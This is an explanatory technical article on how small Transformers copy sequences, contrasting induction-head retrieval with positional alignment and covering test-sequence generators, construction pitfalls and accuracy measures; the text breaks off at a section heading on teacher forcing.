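# Copying tasks as a test of induction-style retrieval in small Transformers, and what fine-tuning changes

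## Background: how a Transformer copies a sequence

In a copying task, a language model receives a sequence of symbols, usually followed by a separator, and must reproduce it. Although a short computer program can do this, the task interests researchers because a neural network can produce the right output in more than one way, and some of those ways fail on inputs slightly different from the training data.

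The Transformer is the design behind nearly all current language models. When copying a sequence, it can find the next symbol by matching what it has just written against the earlier text (content-based retrieval), or by using the symbol's position in the source, whatever the symbols are (positional alignment). The two methods agree on many inputs, so we can't tell from a correct copy alone which one the model used.

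Large models also fail at copying. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro strings full of repeated stretches, all well within the length these models accept. Each model miscopied a substantial fraction of the strings. The researchers conjecture that the models match local context when they should be locating positions.

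### Tokens, attention and layers

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or single characters. In the examples below, every letter is one token. A language model's only operation is next-token prediction. It uses the tokens so far to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. To generate text, a program picks a token based on these probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the model again. Copying four letters therefore takes four predictions, and each can use the letters already written.

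A Transformer keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each position in the input. Each vector starts as an encoding of the token at that position, and each layer of the model adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel, since later layers can use what earlier layers added. A layer usually has a set of attention heads, which work in parallel, and a small feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. Only the attention heads move information between positions, so an explanation of copying is mostly about them.

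An attention head computes three vectors at each position: a query, a key and a value. To update position *i*, the head takes the dot product of the query at *i* with the key at each position *j* up to and including *i*; later positions are out of reach. Softmax turns these products into weights that add up to one. The head then sums the values with these weights and writes the result into position *i*. Leaving out a scaling constant, and writing $x_i$ for the vector at position *i*:

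$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The learned matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ affect a head's output only through two products. The query-key product, $W_Q^\top W_K$, determines which tokens the head attends to, and the output-value product, $W_O W_V$, determines what it copies from them. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this separation with a thought experiment in which they run a model made only of attention layers, record all the attention weights, then run it again with those weights frozen. In the second run, the output is a linear function of the tokens.

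Attention has almost no information about token order without a positional encoding. Learned absolute encodings add a different vector at each position. RoPE, which most current language models use, rotates queries and keys by an angle that grows with position, so position affects the attention score only through the distance between two tokens.

Pretraining sets a model's weights by training it to predict the next token in a large body of text. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a narrower set of examples. Both change the weights to improve the model's predictions without specifying how it should make them, so researchers have to find the resulting mechanism afterwards.

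### The induction circuit, step by step

Suppose a model is copying the source d b a c, with # as the separator. After it has copied three letters, its input is "d b a c # d b a", and the correct next token is c. Elhage and colleagues described a circuit of two attention heads that finds this token.

A previous-token head, in an earlier layer, attends from every position to the position just before it. It writes the identity of that preceding token into the current position, as a kind of mark. After this step the eight positions hold the following:

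| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | d | b | a | c | # | d | b | a |
| Mark (preceding token) | none | d | b | a | c | # | d | b |

An induction head in a later layer makes the prediction at position 8. It builds its query from the current token, a, and its keys from the marks. The query therefore matches position 4, the only position whose mark is a. Position 3 holds the token a but gets no attention, because its mark is b.

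The head's output-value part then reads the token at position 4, which is c, and writes it into position 8. This raises the logit of c, and the model predicts c.

The whole trick is a shift by one place. Elhage and colleagues note that the query looks for something similar to itself and, because the keys have moved one token along, lands on the token that came next. If $t_i$ stands for the token at position *i*, the simplest induction head has an attention score of the form

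$$\text{score}(i, j) = t_i^\top\, W\, t_{j-1}$$

where *W* gives high values when its two arguments are the same token. The token at *j* does not appear in the formula. The identity of c plays no part in the search, and it is the only thing that matters for the copying.

The same rule yields the earlier letters. At position 6 the current token is d, the matching mark is at position 2, and the head copies b. At position 7 it finds the match at position 3 and copies a. At position 5 the current token is the separator, which has not occurred before, so the head finds no match. Without a match, induction heads attend to the start of the sequence and contribute nothing, so another component has to supply the first letter. After the final c, the rule retrieves the separator, so the model also needs a cue to stop.

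The procedure completes the pattern [A][B] … [A] with [B] for any letters A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training. The head is called an induction head because, if B followed A once, it predicts that B will follow A again. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) also considers an anti-induction head, which retrieves the token before the match instead of the one after it.

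This description fits trained models very well if they are small enough. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer Transformer, with one attention head per layer and no feed-forward networks, to look up a label in a list of item-label pairs. They rewrote the weight matrices in terms of tokens and positions so that they could read off the attention scores for any input. One block dominated each matrix. In the first layer, every position attended to the one before it. In the second, the query matched what the first layer had fetched, and the output layer returned the token that the second layer had retrieved.

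Models trained on ordinary text follow this mechanism less exactly. In a comment published alongside *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported a replication. His group replaced the attention scores of individual heads with idealised ones and measured how much of each head's contribution to prediction remained. Attending only to the previous token preserved 99% of the previous-token head's contribution, but the rule traced above preserved only about 65% of the induction head's. Letting the induction head match two preceding tokens as well as one recovered another 10%. Elhage and colleagues later issued a correction reporting that two of the induction heads in their example model also drew on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The one-token match is therefore the core of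 the mechanism, but real heads often use somewhat more context, which can matter a good deal when single tokens repeat.

### Why the circuit normally needs two layers

A head computes each attention score from only two vectors, the one at the current position and the one at the position it might attend to. Before any attention, the vector at position 4 encodes the token c and perhaps the number 4, and the vector at position 8 encodes the token a and perhaps the number 8. As Muşat and colleagues put it, the two share no information at first, so no choice of query and key weights can make them match by content. In a standard Transformer, an attention head in an earlier layer must first copy the a at position 3 to position 4.

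One-layer models also copy, but more crudely. In the one-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined, 10 of the 12 heads copied to a significant degree. These heads attend to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next, given the statistics of the training text, and raise their probability. They cannot look up which token followed the current one the last time it appeared.

The mechanism requires a key that contains the preceding token, and a second layer is the usual way to get one but not the only way. Olsson and colleagues tested this by altering the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, each head could blend the key at a position with the key at the previous position, in a proportion set by training. One-layer models with this change learned to use earlier context in a way that ordinary one-layer models do not. For their mathematical analysis in *From Shortcut to Induction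 Head*, Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) wrote the identity of the preceding token directly into the input at every position, and a single layer was then enough.

Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that some induction heads in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, find the same token by using positions as pointers. In the example above, an earlier head at position 8 would find the previous a at position 3 and copy the position, "3", into position 8. The induction head would then add one and attend to position 4. This mechanism needs positional information in the residual stream, and RoPE does not add any. Despite the arithmetic, this is still content-based retrieval, because the search begins by matching one a with another.

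### Retrieval by position

Positional alignment does not use the letters. In "d b a c # d b a", the current position is 8 and the token to copy is at position 4, four places back. One step earlier, the positions were 7 and 3, also four places apart. A head that always attends four places back will copy the whole source correctly, including the first letter, where the induction head had nothing to match. At that step the current token is the separator at position 5, and the d to copy is four places back at position 1.

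The number four is the length of the source. In general, let the source have length *L* and occupy positions 1 to *L*, with the separator at *L* + 1. The copy of the *k*-th source token is then at position *L* + 1 + *k*. The next token to write is source token *k* + 1, at position *k* + 1. The difference is

$$(L + 1 + k) - (k + 1) = L$$

so every prediction looks back exactly *L* places. Within one sequence the distance is constant. Across sequences of different lengths it is not, and a rule that training has fixed at one length fails at another. Lengthen the source to e d b a c f and let the model copy as far as "e d b a". The current position is now 11, and the letter it needs, c, is six places back at position 5. A head that attends four places back lands on position 7, the separator. The induction circuit is indifferent to the change: it looks for the mark a and finds it at position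 5.

A model can align positions at any length, but it has to work out the distance from the input, for instance by locating the separator and counting the tokens it has written since. This is harder to represent in attention weights. Wen and colleagues point out that relative encodings such as RoPE suit retrieval at a fixed distance much better than retrieval at a distance that depends on the input's length. They suggest that this is why models match similar stretches of text instead.

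When the training data have a regular layout, though, position can be easier to use than matching. Kawata and colleagues built a task in which a trigger token occurs twice in each sequence, and the model has to produce, after the second trigger, the token that followed the first. In their training data, ℓ irrelevant tokens come before the first trigger, and another ℓ come between the answer and the second trigger. The second trigger is then at position *T* = 2ℓ + 3 and the answer at position ℓ + 2, which equals (*T* + 1)/2. With ℓ = 3, for example, the second trigger is at position 9 and the answer at position 5. A model can score 100% on such data by copying the token at the halfway point, without any matching, but it will fail when the two gaps differ.

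These two papers use the word "shortcut" for opposite things. Kawata and colleagues apply it to the positional rule, because that rule fails on new layouts, while Wen and colleagues apply it to the matching of local context, because that fails on text that repeats itself. Each method works on a certain range of inputs, so calling either one a shortcut is a judgement about which inputs the model ought to handle.

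### The repeated random sequence

The standard test for the induction circuit grew out of the work that discovered it, in which Elhage and colleagues studied attention-only models with at most two layers. They first noticed the induction heads' behaviour on the opening paragraph of a *Harry Potter* novel, which is weak evidence because a model may have many reasons to predict a familiar phrase. So they also ran the model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the current one in the earlier copy.

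Random tokens separate retrieval from knowledge of language. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat …", a model might predict "sat" from its knowledge of English, but in a random sequence, no token gives any clue to the next. If the vocabulary has 32 equally likely tokens, no model can correctly guess more than one in 32 tokens of the first half on average. A model can predict every token of the second half with certainty, but only by retrieving it from the first. Any improvement from the first half to the second therefore measures retrieval from context. Random tokens also exclude the cruder copying heads of the one-layer models, which depend on learned statistics about plausible continuations.

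Building on this demonstration, Olsson and colleagues defined an induction head as any head that, on a repeated random sequence, attends to the token that would come next if the pattern repeated (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying). The head's query-key part handles prefix matching, and its output-value part handles copying. To measure prefix matching, they generated 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common ones, repeated the block four times and put a start token in front. Because the definition refers only to behaviour, researchers can apply it to models too large to understand from their weights.

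The same paper links induction heads to in-context learning, which is why they matter outside the study of copying. In-context learning is a language model's ability to predict better as it sees more of a text, without any change to its weights. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models and found that, in those with more than one layer, this ability appeared abruptly early in training, in the same window in which induction heads formed. In small models, disabling the induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning, and in small attention-only models almost all of it seemed to come from them. The researchers did not run this experiment on large models, so the evidence there is mainly correlational. In a model with 13 billion parameters, they did find heads that pass the random-sequence test and also do more than literal copying. When a passage is given in several languages, one of these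 heads attends to the word in another language whose translation should come next.

*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) applies this test to models with an added component that explicitly copies from context. At a length of 128 tokens, ordinary models of the same size had 13 to 15 induction heads and the modified models had only 4, yet the modified models copied better. The number of induction heads is therefore a poor guide to how well a model copies, at least when another part of the model can also copy.

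Repeating a random block does not, however, separate matching by content from alignment by position. With no separator between the repeats, the token to copy is always *L* − 1 places back, so for a block of 25 tokens, a head that always attended 24 places back would look like an induction head. Such a head is unlikely in a model pretrained on ordinary text, which gives little reason to develop one for that particular distance, but likely in a small model trained only on copying examples of a single length. To tell the two methods apart, the experimenter has to build sequences in which they point to different positions.

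## Building the sequences: task variants and token distributions

Whether matching and position lead to the same token depends on the required output and the tokens in the source. Veitsman and colleagues varied the output systematically, using ten small tasks in the same format.

### Ten tasks in one format

In a retrieval task, the model sees a source, a separator and a single query token, and outputs the query token's right or left neighbour in the source. The query token either occurs once in the source or occurs several times, in which case the task specifies whether the first or the last occurrence counts. This gives six retrieval tasks. In the four copying tasks, the model receives no query and reproduces the whole source, forward or backward. The source tokens either never repeat (unique copying) or may repeat (non-unique copying).

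| Task | Input | Output | Matching one token | Position alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right neighbour, unique | d b a c # b | a | enough | fails |
| Left neighbour, unique | d b a c # b | d | enough | fails |
| Right neighbour, first occurrence | c a d b a e # a | d | finds two places | fails |
| Left neighbour, first occurrence | c a d b a e # a | c | finds two places | fails |
| Right neighbour, last occurrence | c a d b a e # a | e | finds two places | fails |
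| Left neighbour, last occurrence | c a d b a e # a | b | finds two places | fails |
| Forward copy, unique | d b a c # | d b a c | enough after the first letter | enough |
| Backward copy, unique | d b a c # | c a b d | enough | enough |
| Forward copy, non-unique | a b a c # | a b a c | ambiguous after a | enough |
| Backward copy, non-unique | a b a c # | c a b a | ambiguous after a | enough |

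In the last column, we assume that the model can locate the separator and count from it, and that the query token's position in the source varies between examples. Position then doesn't help with retrieval, because the layout doesn't show which source token the query will repeat.

An induction head retrieves a token's right neighbour. Retrieving the left neighbour requires an anti-induction head, which uses the same previous-token marks but matches the query against the token itself and copies the mark. In "d b a c # b", the previous-token head has written the mark d at position 2, where the token is b. The anti-induction head matches the final b to position 2 and copies d.

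When the query token occurs twice, the model also needs information about order. For the first occurrence, Veitsman and colleagues describe a circuit with an extra step in which an attention head checks, at every position, whether the token there has appeared before. The circuit then matches the query only against first appearances. The last occurrence is harder to label because whether an occurrence is the last depends on later tokens, and the vector at that position can draw only on earlier ones. This is one reason why C-RASP[pos], a small formal language for predicting which tasks Transformers can extend to longer inputs, separates the two cases.

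Copying amounts to repeated retrieval, with each output token serving as the next query. The query now moves through the source one step at a time, so the model can count the steps instead of matching. In forward copying, the distance back to the next token is always the source length, *L*. In backward copying it changes. After *k* output tokens, the current position is *L* + 1 + *k* and the next token to write is source token *L* − *k*, which gives

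$$(L + 1 + k) - (L - k) = 2k + 1$$

When the model copies "d b a c #" backward, the target is one place back, then three, five and seven. A head that attends a fixed distance back therefore cannot copy backward at any length above one. Position still determines the answer, but the model has to compute the target's position or memorise pairs of positions.

Veitsman and colleagues tested related retrieval tasks on the same strings and changed only the expected answer, so differences in string difficulty cannot explain a gap between left and right retrieval. They stopped at 50 tokens in these prompting experiments because their symbols were letters and digits, and unique copying needs a different symbol for each source token.

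### Making the two methods disagree

The simplest way to break a fixed-distance rule is to vary the source length. Another is to vary the gap between the source and the copy. Adding *g* filler tokens after the separator makes the distance in forward copying *L* + *g*, so the experimenter can change the distance without changing the source. The filler does not affect matching if it shares no tokens with the source.

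If the gap between the two occurrences of the source tokens is constant, a model can solve the task by position alone. For example, each sequence in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) has five source tokens, a target token, ten distractors, and the same five source tokens again, after which the model must predict the target. The final token is always at position 21 and the target at position 6, so attending 15 places back solves every item. This is not a problem in that study, because it examines pretrained models that never trained on the task, but a model trained on these sequences might learn only to attend 15 places back.

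The same study uses altered sequences in which random tokens replace the second occurrence of the five source tokens. Every other token stays in place, so a head that matches tokens finds no match, while a head that attends at a fixed distance still retrieves the target. Comparing the original with the altered version shows whether the prediction depends on the match.

Conflict items go further and make each method predict a different token. Veitsman and colleagues did not need them for retrieval, where position gives no answer, but in forward copying they are the most direct test. One way to build them is to supply a partial copy that starts in the wrong place:

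| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | d | b | a | c | e | f | # | c | e |

Here the copy starts at the fourth source letter instead of the first. A model that matches e, or the pair "c e", predicts f. A model that counts from the separator predicts a, the third source letter, because two letters have followed the separator. A head that attends six places back also retrieves a. If the partial copy skips the first *s* source tokens and contains *k* tokens, matching gives source token *s* + *k* + 1 and counting gives source token *k* + 1. The skip should be longer than the partial copy, as it is here, so that the positional answer is not a letter the model has just written.

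A conflict item has no correct answer, and ordinary copying data contains nothing like it. A model that combines matching and positional copying may favour different methods on different items, so a single item is weak evidence. Using several values of *s* helps because only the matching answer changes with *s*.

The retrieval task from Kawata and colleagues, which has two triggers and equal gaps, allows a gentler version with one irrelevant token before the first trigger and five between the answer and the second trigger. The second trigger is at position 9, as it is with two gaps of three, but the answer moves from position 5 to position 3. A model that copies from the halfway point, position 5, will output an irrelevant token. This item does have a correct answer, because the task's rule still applies.

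### When tokens repeat: "a b a c" and "a a a a"

Repeated tokens also separate the methods, because they make matching unreliable while position still works. Take the source `a b a c` and put the same marker before and after it, so that the input is `# a b a c #`. After the model writes the first `a`, it needs `b`. But `a` occurs twice in the source, followed once by `b` and once by `c`, so matching on one token can't determine which comes next. Veitsman and colleagues call a token like `a` ambiguous because different tokens follow it in different places.

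Two tokens of context are enough to determine the next letter. After the first output letter, the last two tokens are "# a", which occurred once before, followed by b. After "a b a", the last two are "b a", which also occurred once before, followed by c. Without the marker at the front, "# a" would have no earlier occurrence, and a two-token match would fail at the second letter.

When the source is a a a a, local context is not enough to determine when to stop copying. The model has to write another a after three letters and stop after four, but the last three tokens are the same in both cases. The contexts differ only if they reach back to the separator, and using that difference requires positional information about how far the copy has got. *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses such sources to isolate stopping, because every earlier prediction is another a.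 Frontier models often stop too late or too early on them.

Ordinary data can contain both problems. Wen and colleagues generated lists of measurements from simulated signals, such as triangle waves, by repeating one cycle of 2 to 10 values until the list had 200 to 500 values. A triangle wave can pass through the same value on the way up and on the way down, so one value may not be enough to predict the next, but two usually are. Every cycle repeats the same local contexts with the same continuations, so only the number of cycles determines where the list ends.

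Veitsman and colleagues built a less regular version from Lorem Ipsum, a meaningless, Latin-like placeholder text. They shuffled the words within sentences, duplicated some words and repeated some sentences up to four times. Under the Llama 3 tokenizer, a typical paragraph had about 500 tokens but only about 72 distinct ones, 32 of which were ambiguous.

*Beyond Semantics* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) directly tests the use of two-token context. It places five short "episodes" in a long random text, with 200 random tokens between them. Each episode has a context token, an anchor token A shared by all five, and a target token, for instance B A H, C A F or X A M. When the prompt ends in "X A", matching on A alone gives five candidates, while matching on both tokens gives only M. The four Transformers tested usually gave the correct target the highest probability, often with smaller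 peaks at the other targets. These peaks suggest that matches on the shared anchor still contribute to the prediction even when the two tokens together identify the target.

### How often random strings repeat by accident

A source of random letters also contains repeats, and an experimenter should know how many. Suppose *L* tokens are independent and uniform over a vocabulary of *V*. Two windows of *n* tokens, starting at different places, are identical with probability $1/V^n$. There are about $L^2/2$ pairs of starting places, so the expected number of repeated windows is

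$$\frac{L^2}{2V^n}$$

A sequence of 300 lowercase letters has about $L^2/2$ = 45,000 pairs of windows. Dividing by 26² = 676 gives about 67 repeated two-letter windows, by 26³ = 17,576 about 2.6 repeated three-letter windows, and by 26⁴ = 456,976 about 0.1 repeated four-letter windows. The exact number of pairs is slightly smaller because a window cannot start at the last few letters, but the difference is negligible here.

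Each letter occurs about 11 or 12 times in a random string of 300 letters, so a single letter does little to identify a place in the string. Four letters of context are enough to identify every place uniquely in roughly nine strings out of ten. A model that copies these strings perfectly may therefore have no way of copying by position. Guo and colleagues credit Jelassi and colleagues (2024) with the formal result that a two-layer Transformer can copy very long strings by matching windows of *n* tokens, provided that no window repeats.

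By the same formula, the expected number of repeats falls below one when $V^n$ exceeds $L^2/2$. A sequence of 300 binary digits therefore needs 16 tokens of context. At the same length, with a vocabulary of 45,000 tokens, one token of context leaves about one accidental repeat. If the task requires strict uniqueness, the generator has to draw tokens without replacement.

When token frequencies are unequal, the probability that two independent draws give the same token is $q = \sum_i p_i^2$ instead of $1/V$, where $p_i$ is the probability of token *i*. The expected number of repeats is then roughly $L^2 q^n/2$. $1/q$ acts as an effective vocabulary size, which can be far smaller than the real one.

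### Generators

**Uniform sampling from the middle of the vocabulary.** Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, inserted short copying examples into ordinary pretraining text. They drew each token ID independently and uniformly:

$$s_i \sim \text{Uniform}\{\lfloor 0.05V \rfloor, \ldots, \lfloor 0.95V \rfloor\}$$

For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the sequences use IDs 2,500 to 47,500, which leaves out the two ends, where special and rare tokens tend to be. A forward example consists of the sequence, a single space and the sequence again. In a backward example, the second part is reversed. Sabry and Belz tried sequences of 5, 20 and 500 tokens. At this vocabulary size, a 20-token sequence almost never repeats a token, but a 500-token sequence contains about 2.8 repeats on average, so the longest examples are not strictly unique copying.

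**Zipf-shaped frequencies.** In natural text, the frequency of a word is roughly proportional to one over its rank, a regularity known as Zipf's law. A simple generator gives the token of rank *r* the probability

$$p_r = \frac{1/r}{\sum_{j=1}^{V} 1/j}$$

For *V* = 10,000, the effective vocabulary size $1/q$ is only about 58. Switching from uniform to Zipf-shaped sampling therefore changes both how often tokens repeat and how familiar they are, and varying only the sampling rule cannot separate the two effects.

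*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* drew the 16 distinct tokens of each sequence without replacement. The study measured token frequencies in the Pile, its models' training text, and divided the vocabulary into five bands, each spanning a factor of about 3.5 in frequency. Four bands supplied 703 lowercase words each, with matched word lengths. The rarest band had only 97 suitable words, so the study analysed it separately. The control condition used all 2,812 words from the other four bands, weighted by their frequency in the Pile.

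**Imbalanced binary strings.** Wen and colleagues chose a probability *p* for each string, uniformly from 0.05, 0.15, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.85 and 0.95. Each token was the first symbol with probability *p* and the second symbol otherwise. At *p* = 0.95, runs of the common symbol average 20 tokens, and the probability *q* that two tokens match is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. Two separate ten-token windows are then identical about 37% of the time, compared with about 0.1% at *p* = 0.5. Because *p* varies between strings, one data set contains both nearly constant strings and ordinary random ones.

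**Recursive-flip strings.** This generator, also from Wen and colleagues, starts with one random binary token *s*. In each round it draws a random token *c* and replaces *s* with *s* + *c* + *s*, where the plus sign means joining. Starting from 0 and drawing 1, 1 and 0 gives:

- 0 1 0
- 0 1 0 1 0 1 0
- 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 0 0 1 0 1 0 1 0

After *K* rounds the string has $2^{K+1} - 1$ tokens, and the generator cuts it to the desired length. Each block occurs again later, so a model that matches the wrong occurrence still outputs correct tokens until the block ends, where the continuations can differ. The generator makes one random choice at the start and one in each round, so only 1,024 different strings of 1,023 tokens exist. That makes it better suited to testing than to training. In their length-generalization experiments, Wen and colleagues trained small models on imbalanced strings and tested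 them on strings from this generator.

Another generator produces sequences with an adjustable amount of repetition. It draws a random block of 4, 6, 8 or 10 binary tokens, repeats it up to a length of 1,000, then flips each token independently with probability *f*, between 0.02 and 0.30. The measure of repetition is the probability that a block of *m* tokens survives intact, $(1 - f)^m$. For a block of four tokens and a flip probability of 0.02, it is 0.92.

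**Same-letter runs.** Guo and colleagues built strings from runs of one letter. For each run, the generator draws one of 26 letters uniformly and a length *R* from a geometric distribution with switch probability *p*:

$$P(R = r) = p(1 - p)^{r-1}, \qquad r = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$$

The mean run length is 1/*p*. When *p* = 1, every run is one letter long and the string is uniformly random. As *p* approaches 0, the string becomes a single repeated letter. Guo and colleagues set *p* = 1/101 for their "moderately repeated" strings, for a mean of 101. Neighbouring runs share a letter 1 time in 26, so the visible runs are slightly longer than 101 on average.

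Variety depends on the length of the string as well as on *p*. At 30 letters, about three quarters of the moderately repeated strings consist of a single run, just like the one-letter strings. At 1,000 letters, the average string has about 11 runs. Comparing strings of different lengths at fixed *p* therefore also compares different degrees of variety.

Guo and colleagues trained small models on a mixture of 10% uniformly random strings, 10% strings of one repeated letter and 80% strings of runs. They drew source lengths uniformly from 1 to 2,000 and, for each string of runs, drew the mean run length uniformly between 1 and 301. The random strings require short-context matching, the one-letter strings require only stopping at the right length, and the strings of runs cover most of the range between.

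**Permutation designs.** A model may favour certain tokens whatever the context, and if these tokens happen to be near the end of the prompt, the result looks like a preference for recent positions. Bajaj and colleagues removed this confound by averaging. Their generator draws an anchor token *A*, then *N* gaps of random tokens that exclude *A*, and arranges them as

$$A,\ r_1,\ A,\ r_2,\ \ldots,\ A,\ r_N,\ A$$

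Here each $r_i$ stands for a whole gap of tokens, usually ten, drawn without replacement. After the final *A*, the experimenter records the probability the model assigns to the first token of every gap. Across 5,000 such prompts, each non-anchor position has the same distribution of tokens, so any systematic difference between early and late gaps must come from their position in the sequence.

All *N* recorded tokens followed an earlier *A*, so each is a valid result of a one-token match. The design therefore measures which occurrence a model favors, whereas the first- and last-occurrence retrieval tasks specify which one to use. Mistral's model gave more probability to late occurrences, while Falcon-Mamba, which is not a Transformer, gave more to early ones. Bajaj and colleagues varied the number of anchors from 3 to 40 and, in a separate series, varied the length of the gaps.

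**Matching without tokens.** Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, replaced tokens with random vectors. The source consists of *T* independent Gaussian vectors $e_1, \ldots, e_T$. The generator picks an index *t* uniformly from 1 to *T* − 1, and forms the query *e* and the target *v* as

$$e = C e_t + \xi, \qquad v = W e_{t+1} + \varepsilon$$

where *C* and *W* are matrices and $\xi$ and $\varepsilon$ are noise. The model has to find the vector that correlates with the query and output a transformed version of the next one. All source vectors have the same distribution and the index is random, so neither the look of a vector nor its position reveals the match. This makes it a very clean test of content-based retrieval, at the cost of leaving out everything specific to language tokens.

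### Construction errors and their symptoms

A tokenizer may combine several characters into one token. Guo and colleagues note that an OpenAI tokenizer turns 300 b's into 75 copies of the token "bbbb", and 302 b's into the same 75 followed by one "bb". The model's input is then about a quarter as long as the experimenter intended, which changes the task. One sign of this problem is accuracy that jumps depending on the remainder when the length is divided by four, or that differs sharply between models with different tokenizers.

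Wen and colleagues dealt with this by choosing symbols for each model. Where a tokenizer merged single digits, they used "000" and "111" as the two binary symbols, because each is one token. Veitsman and colleagues put spaces between characters. Spaces can also cause a mismatch, because many tokenizers attach a space to the character after it. If the first source letter has no space before it, it can be a different token from its copy, which shows up as errors at the first letter only. The reliable check is to tokenize every finished example and compare the source tokens with the copy tokens one by one.

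**Rare or special token IDs.** Some IDs stand for control tokens, such as the end of a document, and others hardly occur in the training text. A control token in the source can make the model behave as if a new document had begun. If errors occur with the same tokens wherever they appear, the vocabulary is the likely cause. Trimming the ends of the ID range removes most such tokens, but the rest still differ in frequency. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites Niu and colleagues (2025), who found that copying accuracy falls for rare tokens, even though the rule is the same for every token. Rare tokens also tend to be longer and more often capitalised, so that study matched word lengths and used only lowercase words.

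Training on a single source length encourages the model to learn the fixed-distance rule, and accuracy then collapses when the source grows or shrinks by a single token. Drawing lengths from a range prevents this. Models with learned absolute encodings need a further precaution, because the vectors for positions beyond the training range are never trained, and that alone makes the model fail on longer inputs. When Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned such a model on inputs of up to 100 tokens, they added a random offset to all the position numbers in each example, so that every position up to 200 was trained.

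The experiments define copying length differently. In those fine-tuning experiments, a length of 100 covers both the source and the copy, so the source has at most 50 tokens. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, a length of 2,000 refers to the source alone. Comparing the two lengths directly would therefore be off by a factor of two.

A separator gives the model a point to count from, and Wen and colleagues surrounded their binary strings with distinct marker tokens for this purpose. But if the separator or the answer is always in the same position, the model may rely on that position instead of retrieving the answer. A quick check in a retrieval task is to replace the query token with another source token. If the output stays the same, the model is not using the query.

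For long retrieval tests, Veitsman and colleagues placed every occurrence of the query token in the first half of the source. This increases the distance to the answer, so a model that attends only to nearby tokens fails. The same placement would be a poor choice for training data because it would teach the model to ignore the second half.

Gonon and colleagues point out that a model can memorise a small, fixed set of query tokens and match only those, so the circuit looks general on the training distribution but fails on a new query token. They also warn against targets with a distinctive average value, which a model can find without comparing anything with the query.

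**Leakage between training and test.** Randomly generated test strings may also appear in the training set. A million binary training strings with lengths uniform from 1 to 100 include about 10,000 of length ten. Only 1,024 distinct binary strings of that length exist, so a model could memorise them all. If accuracy is high on short binary strings but drops on equally short strings from a larger vocabulary, that is consistent with memorisation, though the larger vocabulary may also be harder in itself. It is safer to remove every test string from the training set and report results by length.

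Strings that repeat a single letter are an extreme case. With a 26-letter alphabet, only 26 exist at any length, so Guo and colleagues' 50 trials per length must include duplicates. The results still show whether a model can stop at that length, but they are less informative than results from 50 different strings would be.

Answers can also leak through the prompt. Veitsman and colleagues showed each pretrained model five worked copying examples before the test string, and took these examples from a separate pool of five-token strings. If they had come from the test set, the prompt could have included the test string with its answer, which the model could then have copied.

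## Scoring the model: accuracy, attention patterns and ablation

Accuracy measures how often the model copies the sequences correctly. It shows which inputs the model copies incorrectly, but accuracy alone rarely shows which method the model used. Attention scores and ablation can help explain these errors.

### Per-token and exact-copy accuracy

Per-token accuracy is the share of tokens the model gets right, and exact-copy accuracy is the share of sequences it reproduces without error. If each token is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, the model copies *L* tokens exactly with probability $p^L$. With 99% per-token accuracy and a length of 100, exact-copy accuracy is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

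| Per-token accuracy | Exact copies, length 10 | Length 100 | Length 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

Errors are often not independent, because some strings are harder than others. Suppose half the strings contain no ambiguous tokens and the model copies them perfectly, while on the other half it gets 98% of tokens right. Average per-token accuracy is still 99%, but exact-copy accuracy at length 100 is now about 57%. A model that makes 100 errors across 100 strings of 100 tokens can make one error in every string and copy none exactly, or make all 100 in one string and copy the other 99 exactly. Neither measure determines the other, so the results should include both.

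A third measure, scoring part of the output separately, can show what kind of mistake the model makes. *Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers* (Friedman, Panigrahi and Chen, 2024) describes small Transformers trained to imitate ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot that picks a template and copies part of the user's sentence into it. Given "It seems like you hate me", ELIZA answers "What makes you think I hate you?" The first two words of each response were unique to its template, so the researchers scored them separately from the whole response. The models quickly learned to choose the right template but took longer to fill it in correctly. Accuracy on the whole response fell considerably as the number of tokens to copy grew, but only slightly as the number of separate segments grew. The models' main difficulties were the copying itself and keeping track of earlier turns in the conversation.

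The number of test strings limits the precision of these figures. With 50 strings per length, an exact-copy accuracy of 37% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Even 50 perfect copies out of 50 are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 6%.

### Teacher forcing, free generation and stopping

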